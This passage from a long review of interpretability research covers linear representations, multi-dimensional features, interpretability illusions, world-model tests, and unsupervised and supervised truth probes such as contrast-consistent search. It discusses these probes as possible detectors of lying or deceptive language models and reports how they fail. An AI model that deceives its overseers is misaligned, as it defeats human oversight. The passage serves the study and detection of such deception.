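where each vᵢ is a fixed direction and fᵢ is the strength of a feature, which is zero most of the time. The directions are only nearly at right angles.

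In two dimensions, for example, three directions can be 120 degrees apart at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Treating negative values as zero gives the correct strength for all three features. If the second and third features are both active with strength 1, the activation is (−1, 0), and its projection onto each of their directions is only 0.5. Superposition therefore works well only if features are rarely active together.

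Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) stated the hypothesis formally. A language model gives each possible next token a probability that grows with the product of two vectors, one for the text so far and one for the token. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates their definition, a concept such as "the next word is feminine" has a linear representation if adding a particular direction to the text's vector raises the probability of the concept without affecting unrelated concepts. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), their main contribution was to connect three meanings of "linear": a concept is a subspace, a linear probe can read it, or an intervention can change it.

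The connection depends on how one measures angles. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. Doubling the first number in every text vector and halving it in every token vector leaves their products, and therefore the model's predictions, unchanged. But the directions become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not at right angles. Park and colleagues therefore defined a *causal inner product*, a way of measuring angles under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles.

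Linguistic probing supplied only part of the evidence for this hypothesis. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites six works in support of it. Three are linguistic probing papers, by Conneau and colleagues, Hewitt and Manning, and Tenney and colleagues. The others are the word-vector work, a study of truth in language models and the Othello reanalysis. Linguists had shown that linear probes could recover a great deal of grammar, and they provided the method and the controls. But not all their results fit the claim that each concept is a single direction. Hewitt and Manning's probe needed at least 64 dimensions to recover syntax trees most accurately, which supports a claim about linear subspaces, not single directions.

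### Concepts that need more than one direction

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues accepted one part of the hypothesis, that an activation is a sum of a few features, but challenged the other, that each feature lies along a single line.

Their best example is the days of the week. In the small model GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days lie in order around a circle. If Monday is at angle zero and the days are 51.4 degrees apart, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62 along the direction that points at Monday, and Thursday and Friday both score −0.90. A slightly tilted direction gives each day a different score but interleaves the two halves of the week. In two dimensions, the days stay in order, and "two days later" is a rotation.

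Latitude and longitude can vary separately, so they are two one-dimensional features rather than one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues called a feature *irreducible* if no rotation of the axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. They searched for such features by grouping similar directions from sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2, the circles for weekdays, months and years were among the top 30 of 1,000 groups on their measure of irreducibility.

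To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers then moved an activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle but answered only 8 of 49 questions correctly, so a clear geometric pattern doesn't mean a model can use it.

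The circles may be less continuous than they look. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral's activations for "very early on Monday" shifted around the circle toward Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests whether the surrounding text instead moves the activation for reasons unrelated to time. It takes 49,678 natural passages that end in a weekday and replaces that word with each of the seven days in turn. If the text alone causes the shift, the shift should appear in all seven versions. As its title indicates, the paper favors separate spokes for the days over a continuous ring.

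Engels and colleagues were unsure why they hadn't found more such features, so they hadn't shown that most concepts are multi-dimensional. A circle in a plane is still linear in a weaker sense, because a linear probe with two outputs can read it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, discussed earlier, describes a stronger exception, in which a probe must multiply activation values.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes "linear" more precise by separating the claim that activations are sums of feature directions from the claim that a linear reader can recover each feature from the sum. The three directions in two dimensions satisfy the first claim but not the second, since a linear reader can't recover three independent strengths from two numbers. A nonlinear reader can when few features are active. The paper proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with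 the number of neurons even when both claims hold.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. The difference matters because doubling one coordinate in the example above changed angles but not predictions. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that, under specific conditions, certain linear properties hold in either all or none of the models that make identical predictions. Whether a model has these properties would then depend on what it predicts and not on accidents of training. But real models' predictions agree only approximately, and the theorem doesn't show which concepts are linear.

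### Edits that work through an unused path

Amnesic probing had already shown that the effects of erasing information are hard to interpret. Makelov and colleagues found a problem with experiments in which an edit changes the output exactly as predicted. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The output is always x and comes entirely from the third value. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

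Suppose the input is 3, so the hidden values are (3, 0, 3). To make the network behave as if the input were 5, a researcher replaces only the part of the activation along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding part from a run on 5. The hidden values become (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as intended. But the direction doesn't include the third value, which normally carries the signal. The edit worked because the first value differed between the two inputs, and this difference changed the second value from 0 to 1.

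Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2. The task was to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John hands milk to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". They searched for a direction inside one block of layer 8 that would make the model switch names. Replacing the activation along this direction cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Yet replacing the block's whole activation slightly strengthened that preference, and earlier research had found that the block contributed little to the task. The block has 3,072 units but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can't affect anything later. When they removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%.

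In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction between illusory and genuine directions is artificial in the three-number example, since rotating the hidden values turns one into the other. Makelov and colleagues' argument is stronger for GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix values from different parts of the model.

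The Othello edits are probably less exposed to this problem. Nanda and colleagues took their directions from probes trained to read the board, rather than searching for directions that changed the output. They also edited the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds, where Makelov and colleagues consider illusions less likely. In GPT-2, a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% after the same kind of removal.

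### Good predictions without a coherent world

Even a genuine edit tests only one square at a time. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network's predictions describe one consistent world. Predicting legal next moves is a weak test of this. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, a network that picks columns at random will almost always make a legal move without tracking the board.

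They therefore tested *compression*, which requires a network to allow the same continuations after any two sequences that lead to the same state. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen move with another legal one. They applied both tests to Li and colleagues' Othello networks and to new networks trained on directions for routes through Manhattan. The table gives the share of states that passed the compression test, and the share of games or routes that stayed valid when each move had a 1% or 10% chance of a random detour.

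| Network | Compression | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 10% | 69% | 8% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0% | 66% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 99% | 97% |

Nearly all of the turns the Manhattan networks predicted were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time in the first network and 99% in the second. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the second network's routes, the map had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. So a probe can find the location accurately in a network whose routes don't fit any possible city. The Othello network trained on random games passed, which supports the original claim about it, but the one trained on championship games failed, possibly because expert games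 show only a narrow range of play.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a network relies on when it learns a new task. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999), then trained it to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the masses and the squared distance. A formula fitted to the network's predictions bore no resemblance to that law and differed between samples of solar systems. For one sample, the formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass.

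The same paper fine-tuned Othello networks on small datasets in which each board had a random label of 0 or 1. A network that represents games as boards should give the same label to two games that reach the same board. On this test the transformer scored 0.703, no better than the 0.708 of one with no previous training on Othello. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the board, the predicted boards were often wrong but still implied the right legal moves. They concluded that the networks recover enough of the board to find legal moves and tend to group together boards with the same legal moves.

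This contradicts the probing results less directly than it seems to, because a linear probe can find the board in the activations of a network that relies on something coarser when it learns a new task. Vafa and colleagues also point out that their test depends only on whether two boards are the same, so relabeling discs from black and white to mine and yours can't change the result. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes might wrongly indicate a sound world model, and proposes searching instead for sequences that expose errors.

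The Othello work tested the linearity assumption most directly, and the result depended on how the board squares were labeled. The weekday circles showed that a concept may also need more than one direction. Comparison with an untrained network supported the presence assumption. Edits to the network's representation of the board supported the use assumption, although the results on unused paths and new tasks limit how much a successful edit can establish. None of these experiments tested the ownership assumption.

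## Finding truth without labels, 2022 to 2024

Researchers could check the Othello probes against the true board, but they have no such check for questions that nobody can answer, the problem that the 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge posed. Burns, Ye and colleagues worried that labels would carry people's mistakes into a probe, so in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) they proposed one that trains without labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and researchers can check whether a probe follows that rule without knowing which of the two is true. Burns and colleagues searched for a direction in the model's activations that follows the rule, expecting that few features other than truth would.

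### The algorithm

They called the method *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). It has six steps:

1. Write each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". For example, "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activation at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.
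4. Fit a linear probe by minimizing a loss that depends only on its two outputs for each question.
5. Average the two outputs into one answer per question.
6. Decide which of the probe's two sides means "true".

The third step is necessary because the two versions differ in their last word as well as in whether they are true. Without it, the probe could learn to recognize "Yes" instead of truth.

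Let p⁺ be the probe's output for the "Yes" version and p⁻ its output for the "No" version. The loss for one question is the sum of two terms:

consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
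| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A useless probe can minimize either term alone. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has no consistency loss, and one that always outputs 0 has no confidence loss. Together, the two terms push the probe to label one version true and the other false. In the fourth row, the averaged answer is (0.9 + (1 − 0.2)) / 2 = 0.85, which means "Yes".

The last two rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so the loss can't show whether a probe gets every question right or every question wrong. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the test labels and kept the more accurate one, so CCS could never score below 50%. They also described a way to choose without labels, but didn't test it. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain" on opposite sides. One of the two must be false, so "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" is false too,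 and whichever side the probe puts it on is the false side.

### What it achieved

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with two other methods on ten sets of questions. The first was to prompt the model and take the answer with the higher probability, after calibrating the threshold so that half the answers came out each way. The second was a logistic regression probe trained on the correct labels, and they treated its accuracy as a ceiling. The table gives the average accuracy on five models. They left a sixth, T0, out of the averages because its training data included nine of the ten sets.

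| Model | Calibrated prompting | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between prompting and the supervised probe, and nearly two thirds of its average gain came from T5. Its accuracy also varied about half as much as that of direct questions when the researchers reworded the prompts.

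The test closest to the safety problem was meant to make the models answer wrongly. Burns and colleagues put seven questions with absurd answers before each prompt (one answer was that the 1992 Olympics "were held on the moon"), hoping that the models would imitate them. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained to answer questions, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when prompted directly, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have represented the right answer even when it gave the wrong one.

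The evidence is weaker than that. The prefix raised or lowered the prompting accuracy of the other five models by at most 3.2 points, so it hardly misled them and CCS had little to resist. Burns and colleagues added in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and that the misleading one may have lowered accuracy only because it was unlike the model's usual input. The result also depended on where in UnifiedQA they placed the probe. It held in the encoder, which processes the input, but in the decoder, which produces the answer, the accuracy of CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

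An experiment on DeBERTa is better evidence that CCS can detect more than a model's answer. Burns and colleagues put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the prompt, before the product review it described, so that the model's output at the last token had little to do with the label. A classifier built from that output was 71.6% accurate, while CCS was 93.7% accurate. They didn't test CCS on a model that was lying, because they knew of no suitable setup.

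### Where the belief came from

CCS can only work if a model has a direction for truth. Collin Burns, the paper's first author, gave safety researchers three reasons to expect one. First, networks learn features that help them with their task. Image networks learn to detect edges, and language models learn about syntax and sentiment. A feature for truth should also help a language model predict text, because text that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate. Second, features tend to have a simple structure. For this, Burns relied on Chris Olah's claim that features correspond to directions and on the word-vector arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen". Third, truth obeys rules of logic that few other features obey.

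By this point the finding that language models learn syntax had become a background fact, cited in a list of examples without the doubts that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had raised about what syntax probes detect. Burns, however, didn't think the new results showed that current models have beliefs in any meaningful sense. He also didn't think they showed that the method could separate what a model believes from what a person would say, recover knowledge people lack, or expose a deceptive model.

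Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe and compared it with a supervised one, but their paper cites none of the work on probing methods, such as Alain and Bengio, Hewitt and Liang, or Belinkov's review. The closest work they cite is a 2016 paper on gender bias in word embeddings, which an appendix compares to a variant of their method. They do cite a good deal of other language research, on prompting and question answering.

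Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how such gaps arose. They don't discuss CCS, but they trace two communities that studied the same language models separately. Language researchers had run a popular workshop on interpreting neural networks since 2018. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image networks, and the group around him turned to language models in 2021. Many people joined them from outside language research, often because they thought language models might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed publication for fear of speeding up dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers didn't know this work existed. Popular guides for newcomers often began their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, after most of the criticism of probes had appeared.

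At academic conferences, language researchers complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old methods. One of them, Jacob Andreas, joked in 2023 about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, also reports the newcomers' reply that detailed accounts of a network's mechanisms give deeper insight into its behavior. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that many of the old criticisms of probing also apply to newer linear probes.

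For CCS, the missing literature included two useful controls, Zhang and Bowman's untrained networks and Hewitt and Liang's random labels. Safety researchers applied close equivalents of both to CCS within about a year.

### Any yes/no feature can score perfectly

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss has no special connection to truth. Let h be any feature that assigns each question a 0 or a 1, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its consistency loss is

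(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = (h − h)² = 0.

The probe's confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The total loss is therefore the lowest possible. The averaged answer is (h + 1 − (1 − h)) / 2 = h, which is exactly the value of the feature.

In the table, h is 1 if the question contains a digit.

| Question | Correct answer | h | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Probe's answer |
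|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Are frogs mammals? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

This probe is perfectly consistent and confident, but right half the time. Farquhar and colleagues also proved a second theorem, for probes whose loss isn't zero. Replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on any chosen set of questions reverses the probe's answers to those questions without changing its loss, provided that the confidence term treats high and low probabilities alike, which required a small correction to the original formula. Any probe can therefore be turned into a probe for any other yes/no feature with the same loss.

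The theorems concern which features the loss allows. They don't show that a linear probe can compute such a feature from real activations or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this in experiments.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

In the first experiment, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Their main model was Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews well without the extra words, but accuracy fell to 50% when the words were added. A substantial number of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts. Whether a probe did so depended only on its random starting weights. Supervised logistic regression worked well in all their experiments, so the activations still carried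 information about the reviews.

It is not obvious how a linear probe could do this, because "Banana" appears in both versions of a prompt, but a low loss requires opposite outputs for the two. The probe would have to combine the extra word with the answer, and the third step of CCS removes the answer. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) that the probe can still work if the model stores the combination as a separate direction. Suppose each activation holds three numbers: one for the extra word (1 for "Banana", −1 for "Shed"), one for the answer (1 for "positive", −1 for "negative") and their product.

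| Prompt ends with | Activation | After subtracting group averages |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| negative. Banana | (1, −1, −1) | (1, 0, −1) |
| positive. Shed | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 0, −1) |
| negative. Shed | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |

The subtraction sets the second number to zero but leaves the product unchanged. A probe with a weight of 5 on the product outputs 0.99 for "positive. Banana" and 0.01 for "negative. Banana", and the reverse for "Shed". Its loss is almost zero, and its averaged answer is "positive" for every review followed by "Banana". The truth of a labeled review is also a product, because the label is correct when it matches the review's sentiment. CCS therefore needs the model to store such a product, but its loss doesn't favor the product of answer and sentiment over the product of answer and added word. According to Farquhar and colleagues,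 the probe finds whichever is most prominent in the activations.

Real data rarely contain a stray word like "Banana", so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on reviews with whom everyone agrees and whose answers everyone copies. It then gave the review, followed at random by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". It ended with "I think it is" and a label. CCS and the other unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. On a model trained to follow instructions, the result was equally clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically.

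Farquhar and colleagues presented this as a sign that such methods may find a simulated character's beliefs instead of the model's own knowledge. In a footnote, they give a simpler explanation, that the probe only detects whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice or each word appears once. The prompt also strongly suggested that the speaker would copy Alice, because it said that everyone does.

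In a third experiment, the prompt contained no opinion about the text in question. In the examples before each question, Alice sorted texts by topic correctly, except those about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. When the final text was about a company, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer, while simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right one. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result on three other models, where CCS stayed accurate. There is therefore only weak evidence that CCS picks up a character's unstated views, but good evidence that it can pick up prominent features of the text instead of the truth.

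In their last prompt experiment, Farquhar and colleagues changed the instructions without adding a feature for a probe to find. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and compared three prompts: a plain one, one that said to take each question literally and ignore popular myths, and one that gave those instructions to a "Professor Smith". On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods did better with the instructions, with or without the professor. Farquhar and colleagues argued that a detector of knowledge shouldn't depend on such details. Burns and colleagues could answer that CCS works only if the model actively evaluates whether its input is true, and that an instruction to be literal might make it do so. But CCS was designed for people who have no labels, and they have no way to tell which prompt to trust.

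### What the contrast pairs explain

Burns and colleagues had also tried a simpler method, *principal component analysis* (PCA), which takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. It averaged 70.1% on the same five models, against 71.2% for CCS. Scott Emmons, an AI safety researcher, cited these numbers in 2023 to argue that almost all of the performance comes from the contrast pairs and little from the logical loss. Farquhar and colleagues' results largely supported this. CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than two independent methods of equal accuracy would.

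Farquhar and colleagues described PCA as ignoring logical consistency altogether, but a short calculation that Laurito and colleagues set out suggests otherwise. Let X be the projection of a "Yes" activation onto a direction and Y the projection of the matching "No" activation. Both have an average of zero after the third step of CCS, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY),

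where E stands for the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when the projections lie far from zero, which is a form of confidence. The last adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which is a form of consistency. If X is 1 and Y is −1 for half of the questions, and the reverse for the rest, the variance is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If X always equals Y, it is 0. PCA on contrast pairs therefore rewards roughly what the CCS loss rewards, which would explain why the two agree. The logical loss isn't idle, then, but it is an elaborate way of looking for the most prominent difference between the two halves of a pair.

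*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) tested untrained linear probes with random weights, which averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. One reason is that the last step of CCS counts a direction that is right 25% of the time as right 75% of the time. The proper baseline is thus well above 50%. CCS still beat it, and one of the method's developers replied that going from 75% to 95%, as in the most favorable cases, removes four out of five errors.

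In the method's favor, Roger also found that a single CCS probe trained on all the datasets at once did about as well as a separate probe for each, so it wasn't picking up a different quirk in every dataset. But on new questions, the probes often classified both versions of a question as true, or both as false. Their loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is what a probe gets by answering 0.4 every time. Their averaged answers were still accurate, but that accuracy can't come from obeying the rule of negation, because the probes broke it so often.

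### Few candidates or many

Burns had foreseen that a probe might find "what a human would say" instead of what the model represents as true, and had suggested a way around this. Burns guessed that a model may represent a few truth-like features for any input, such as whether it is true and whether a person would think so, but doubted that it would consistently represent what Bill Gates in particular would think unless the prompt raised the question. If there are only a few such features, researchers could run a method like CCS repeatedly, list every logically consistent feature, and choose among them. Burns imagined that two to eight candidates would be left, and thought that even a thousand would be manageable, since ten yes/no facts can single out one of 1,024 candidates.

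Without labels, researchers could use questions that no person can answer to distinguish a feature for human opinion from one for the model's own view. On these questions, the human-opinion feature should give probabilities near 50%, while the feature for the model's view should give probabilities near 0% or 100%.

Farquhar and colleagues disagreed about how many consistent sets of views a model would represent. Language models can represent a great many features, and tracking the views of political groups, cultures, believers in superstitions and famous individuals would help a model trained on the internet predict what they write. Each set of views is roughly consistent, so adding further rules of logic to the loss wouldn't exclude them. Burns's test for human opinion wouldn't exclude a well-informed character either, since the model could represent that character as confident where people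 are not.

The Alice experiments don't settle this dispute, because every prompt named Alice. Burns allowed that a prompt can bring up features, but his guess was about the features a model represents regardless of the prompt. To test it, someone would have to look for the opinions of people the prompt never mentions.

Roger tried to count the directions that could represent a model's beliefs. After training a CCS probe, Roger trained a second whose direction had to be at a right angle to the first, then a third at a right angle to both, and so on for 20 rounds. Amnesic probing had used much the same procedure to remove grammatical information. Accuracy barely fell over those rounds. On UnifiedQA, the first two probes were right 92% and 91% of the time. Roger concluded that at least 20 directions were good candidates for the model's beliefs, and that choosing among them and their combinations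 would take at least 20 yes/no facts.

The developer who had replied about random probes objected that 20 different directions can all give the same answers. Suppose that every true statement has the activation (1, 1, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, −1). Each of the three numbers sorts the statements perfectly on its own, so three probes at right angles to each other give the same answer to every question. Erasing the first number leaves two that still sort the statements, but erasing the direction (1, 1, 1) turns every activation into zeros.

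Roger's data are consistent with this. Removing the single direction between the average true activation and the average false one reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%. On these datasets, the 20 probes were probably all detecting the same feature. This doesn't show that the feature is the model's belief, because people know the answers to these questions, and on such questions a model's view would almost always match a person's.

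### Repairs and later work

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* notes that Burns and colleagues trained CCS only on datasets in which the two answers were equally common, and shows that it can fail when they aren't. The third step of the method may explain why. Suppose that a direction has the value 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and that the right answer to 90% of the questions is "Yes". The "Yes" versions then average 0.8 and the "No" versions −0.8, and subtracting these averages removes much of the difference between true and false. The variance in the formula above falls from 4 to 1.44, so another feature can more easily dominate. Balancing a dataset requires knowing the answers, so the method depends on labels more than it appears to.

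Several researchers tried to repair contrast-consistent search (CCS). In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues replaced the loss with one that has an adjustable setting. At one value, it yields nearly the same probe as CCS. They tentatively found that another value gives higher accuracy.

Laurito and colleagues kept the loss and changed the third step. Their method, *cluster normalization*, averages the two activations in each pair and clusters the pairs by these averages. It then subtracts the "Yes" and "No" averages separately within each cluster. In the invented example, both banana prompts average to (1, 0, 0) and both shed prompts to (−1, 0, 0), so the pairs form a banana cluster and a shed cluster. Within the banana cluster, the product is always 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", so subtracting the averages now removes the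 product.

On Mistral-7B, with random words added to the prompts, the repair raised the accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77 and that of the PCA method from 0.51 to 0.81. A supervised probe reached 0.94. The repair depends on the clusters following the distraction. If the pairs clustered by the sentiment of the reviews instead, "positive" would be true throughout one cluster, and the subtraction would remove the signal that separates true answers from false ones. The improved scores suggest that this didn't usually happen. Laurito and colleagues say their method doesn't address the harder problem of separating what a model knows from what it simulates someone else knowing.

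Schouten and Bloem (2025) argued that a probe should optimize *relative* contrast consistency, and showed that this turns the search into an eigenproblem, a standard matrix calculation with an exact solution. The calculation replaces training from a random start, which removes one source of the variation that Farquhar and colleagues saw between probes. It also assigns each direction a number that researchers can interpret, and it extends to more than one feature at a time. The new method performed about as well as CCS, but it doesn't answer the objection that features other than truth are consistent too. In 2026, von Klinski and colleagues published tests for lie detectors similar to the "Banana" and "Shed" test that exposed this problem in CCS.

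Researchers tested the identity assumption most severely in this work. The banana experiment showed that an unsupervised probe can detect an irrelevant word instead of truth. The Alice experiments challenged the ownership assumption, but they could not show whether the probe had detected a character's belief or only a matching word. CCS probes passed some tests of transfer between datasets, but all of those tests used questions that people can answer.

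## Truth probes trained on labels, and what would count as a belief

Contrast-consistent search used no labels, so that people's mistakes could not enter the probe. Other researchers kept the labels but used only statements that hardly anyone disputes, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba". Their probes worked well enough to raise the philosophical question of what a probe would have to find inside a model before anyone should call it a belief.

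### A classifier for true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a language model needs some notion of truth to predict text well. For example, a remark about old misconceptions is likely after "The sun orbits the Earth", while a sentence about the other planets is more likely after "The Earth orbits the sun". Burns had given a similar reason for expecting a truth feature.

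Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six topics. For cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies, they turned tables of facts into sentences and made false ones by taking a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the sixth topic, scientific facts, they used ChatGPT to write true statements and their opposites, which two people checked. Their probe took the activation at the end of a statement and estimated the probability that the statement was true. It was a small network with three hidden layers, so its success couldn't show that models store truth linearly. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed just by learning facts about cities, for example.

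On Llama 2 7B, the probe was right on 83% of the statements in the left-out topic, ranging from 69% for chemical elements to 92% for cities. On OPT-6.7b, it averaged 71%. These figures are for the best of five layers. Training the same classifier on BERT's activations gave 54%, and so did asking OPT directly after showing it a few solved examples. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels, the classifier fitted only 62.5% of its own training statements, compared with 86.4% for the real labels, so it wasn't simply memorizing the real labels. This test roughly resembles Hewitt and Liang's use of random labels, though Azaria and Mitchell cite no work on linguistic probing.

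The word "lying" in their title overstates what the experiment tested. People or ChatGPT wrote nearly all the statements, and the model only read them. In a smaller test on 245 sentences that OPT wrote itself, the best accuracy was 64%, or 71% after they used some of the sentences to choose a better threshold. OPT had no reason to mislead anyone, so its false sentences were mistakes. Azaria and Mitchell usually put "believes" in quotation marks, but later descriptions were less careful. They named the method Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) calls it the "Self-Awareness Probe for Large Model Activations" and credits it with finding a form of self-awareness. *LUMOS* (2026) uses the correct name and applies the method to multiple-choice questions, choosing the answer it scores highest.

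### What happened when the statements contained "not"

Azaria and Mitchell's statements included very few negations. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes on LLaMA 30b and tested them on statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. The last column of the table gives results for probes whose training data also included negated statements from the other topic and the affirmative versions of the test statements.

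| Topic and layer | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, last layer | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Scientific facts, fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Scientific facts, eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| Companies, last layer | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Companies, fourth from last | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
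| Companies, eighth from last | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

Accuracy on scientific facts fell by more than 40 points. A probe that ignored "not" would give a statement and its negation the same answer, so it would be right on only about 18% of the negated facts. The actual scores, 37% to 41%, suggest that "not" had some influence on the probes but usually too little to reverse their answers. A single example can hide this failure, since Azaria and Mitchell's own probe had correctly given "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" only a 0.08 probability of being true.

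Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes on pairs of a statement and its negation. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At two of the three layers, their average output was at least 0.97 for affirmative sentences and at most 0.04 for negated ones. The probes had learned which sentence contained "not", although the method subtracts the average of each group to prevent this.

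More varied training data might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann raised a more general objection. Researchers can label only settled claims, which rules out "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase". Among settled claims, nearly everything true is also commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so a probe could track any of those properties and score just as well. Researchers can test some of these alternatives, for example by using popular misconceptions that experts know are false. But nobody can label a true statement that no expert accepts, which is the same problem as in the diamond vault.

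### The difference between the true and false averages

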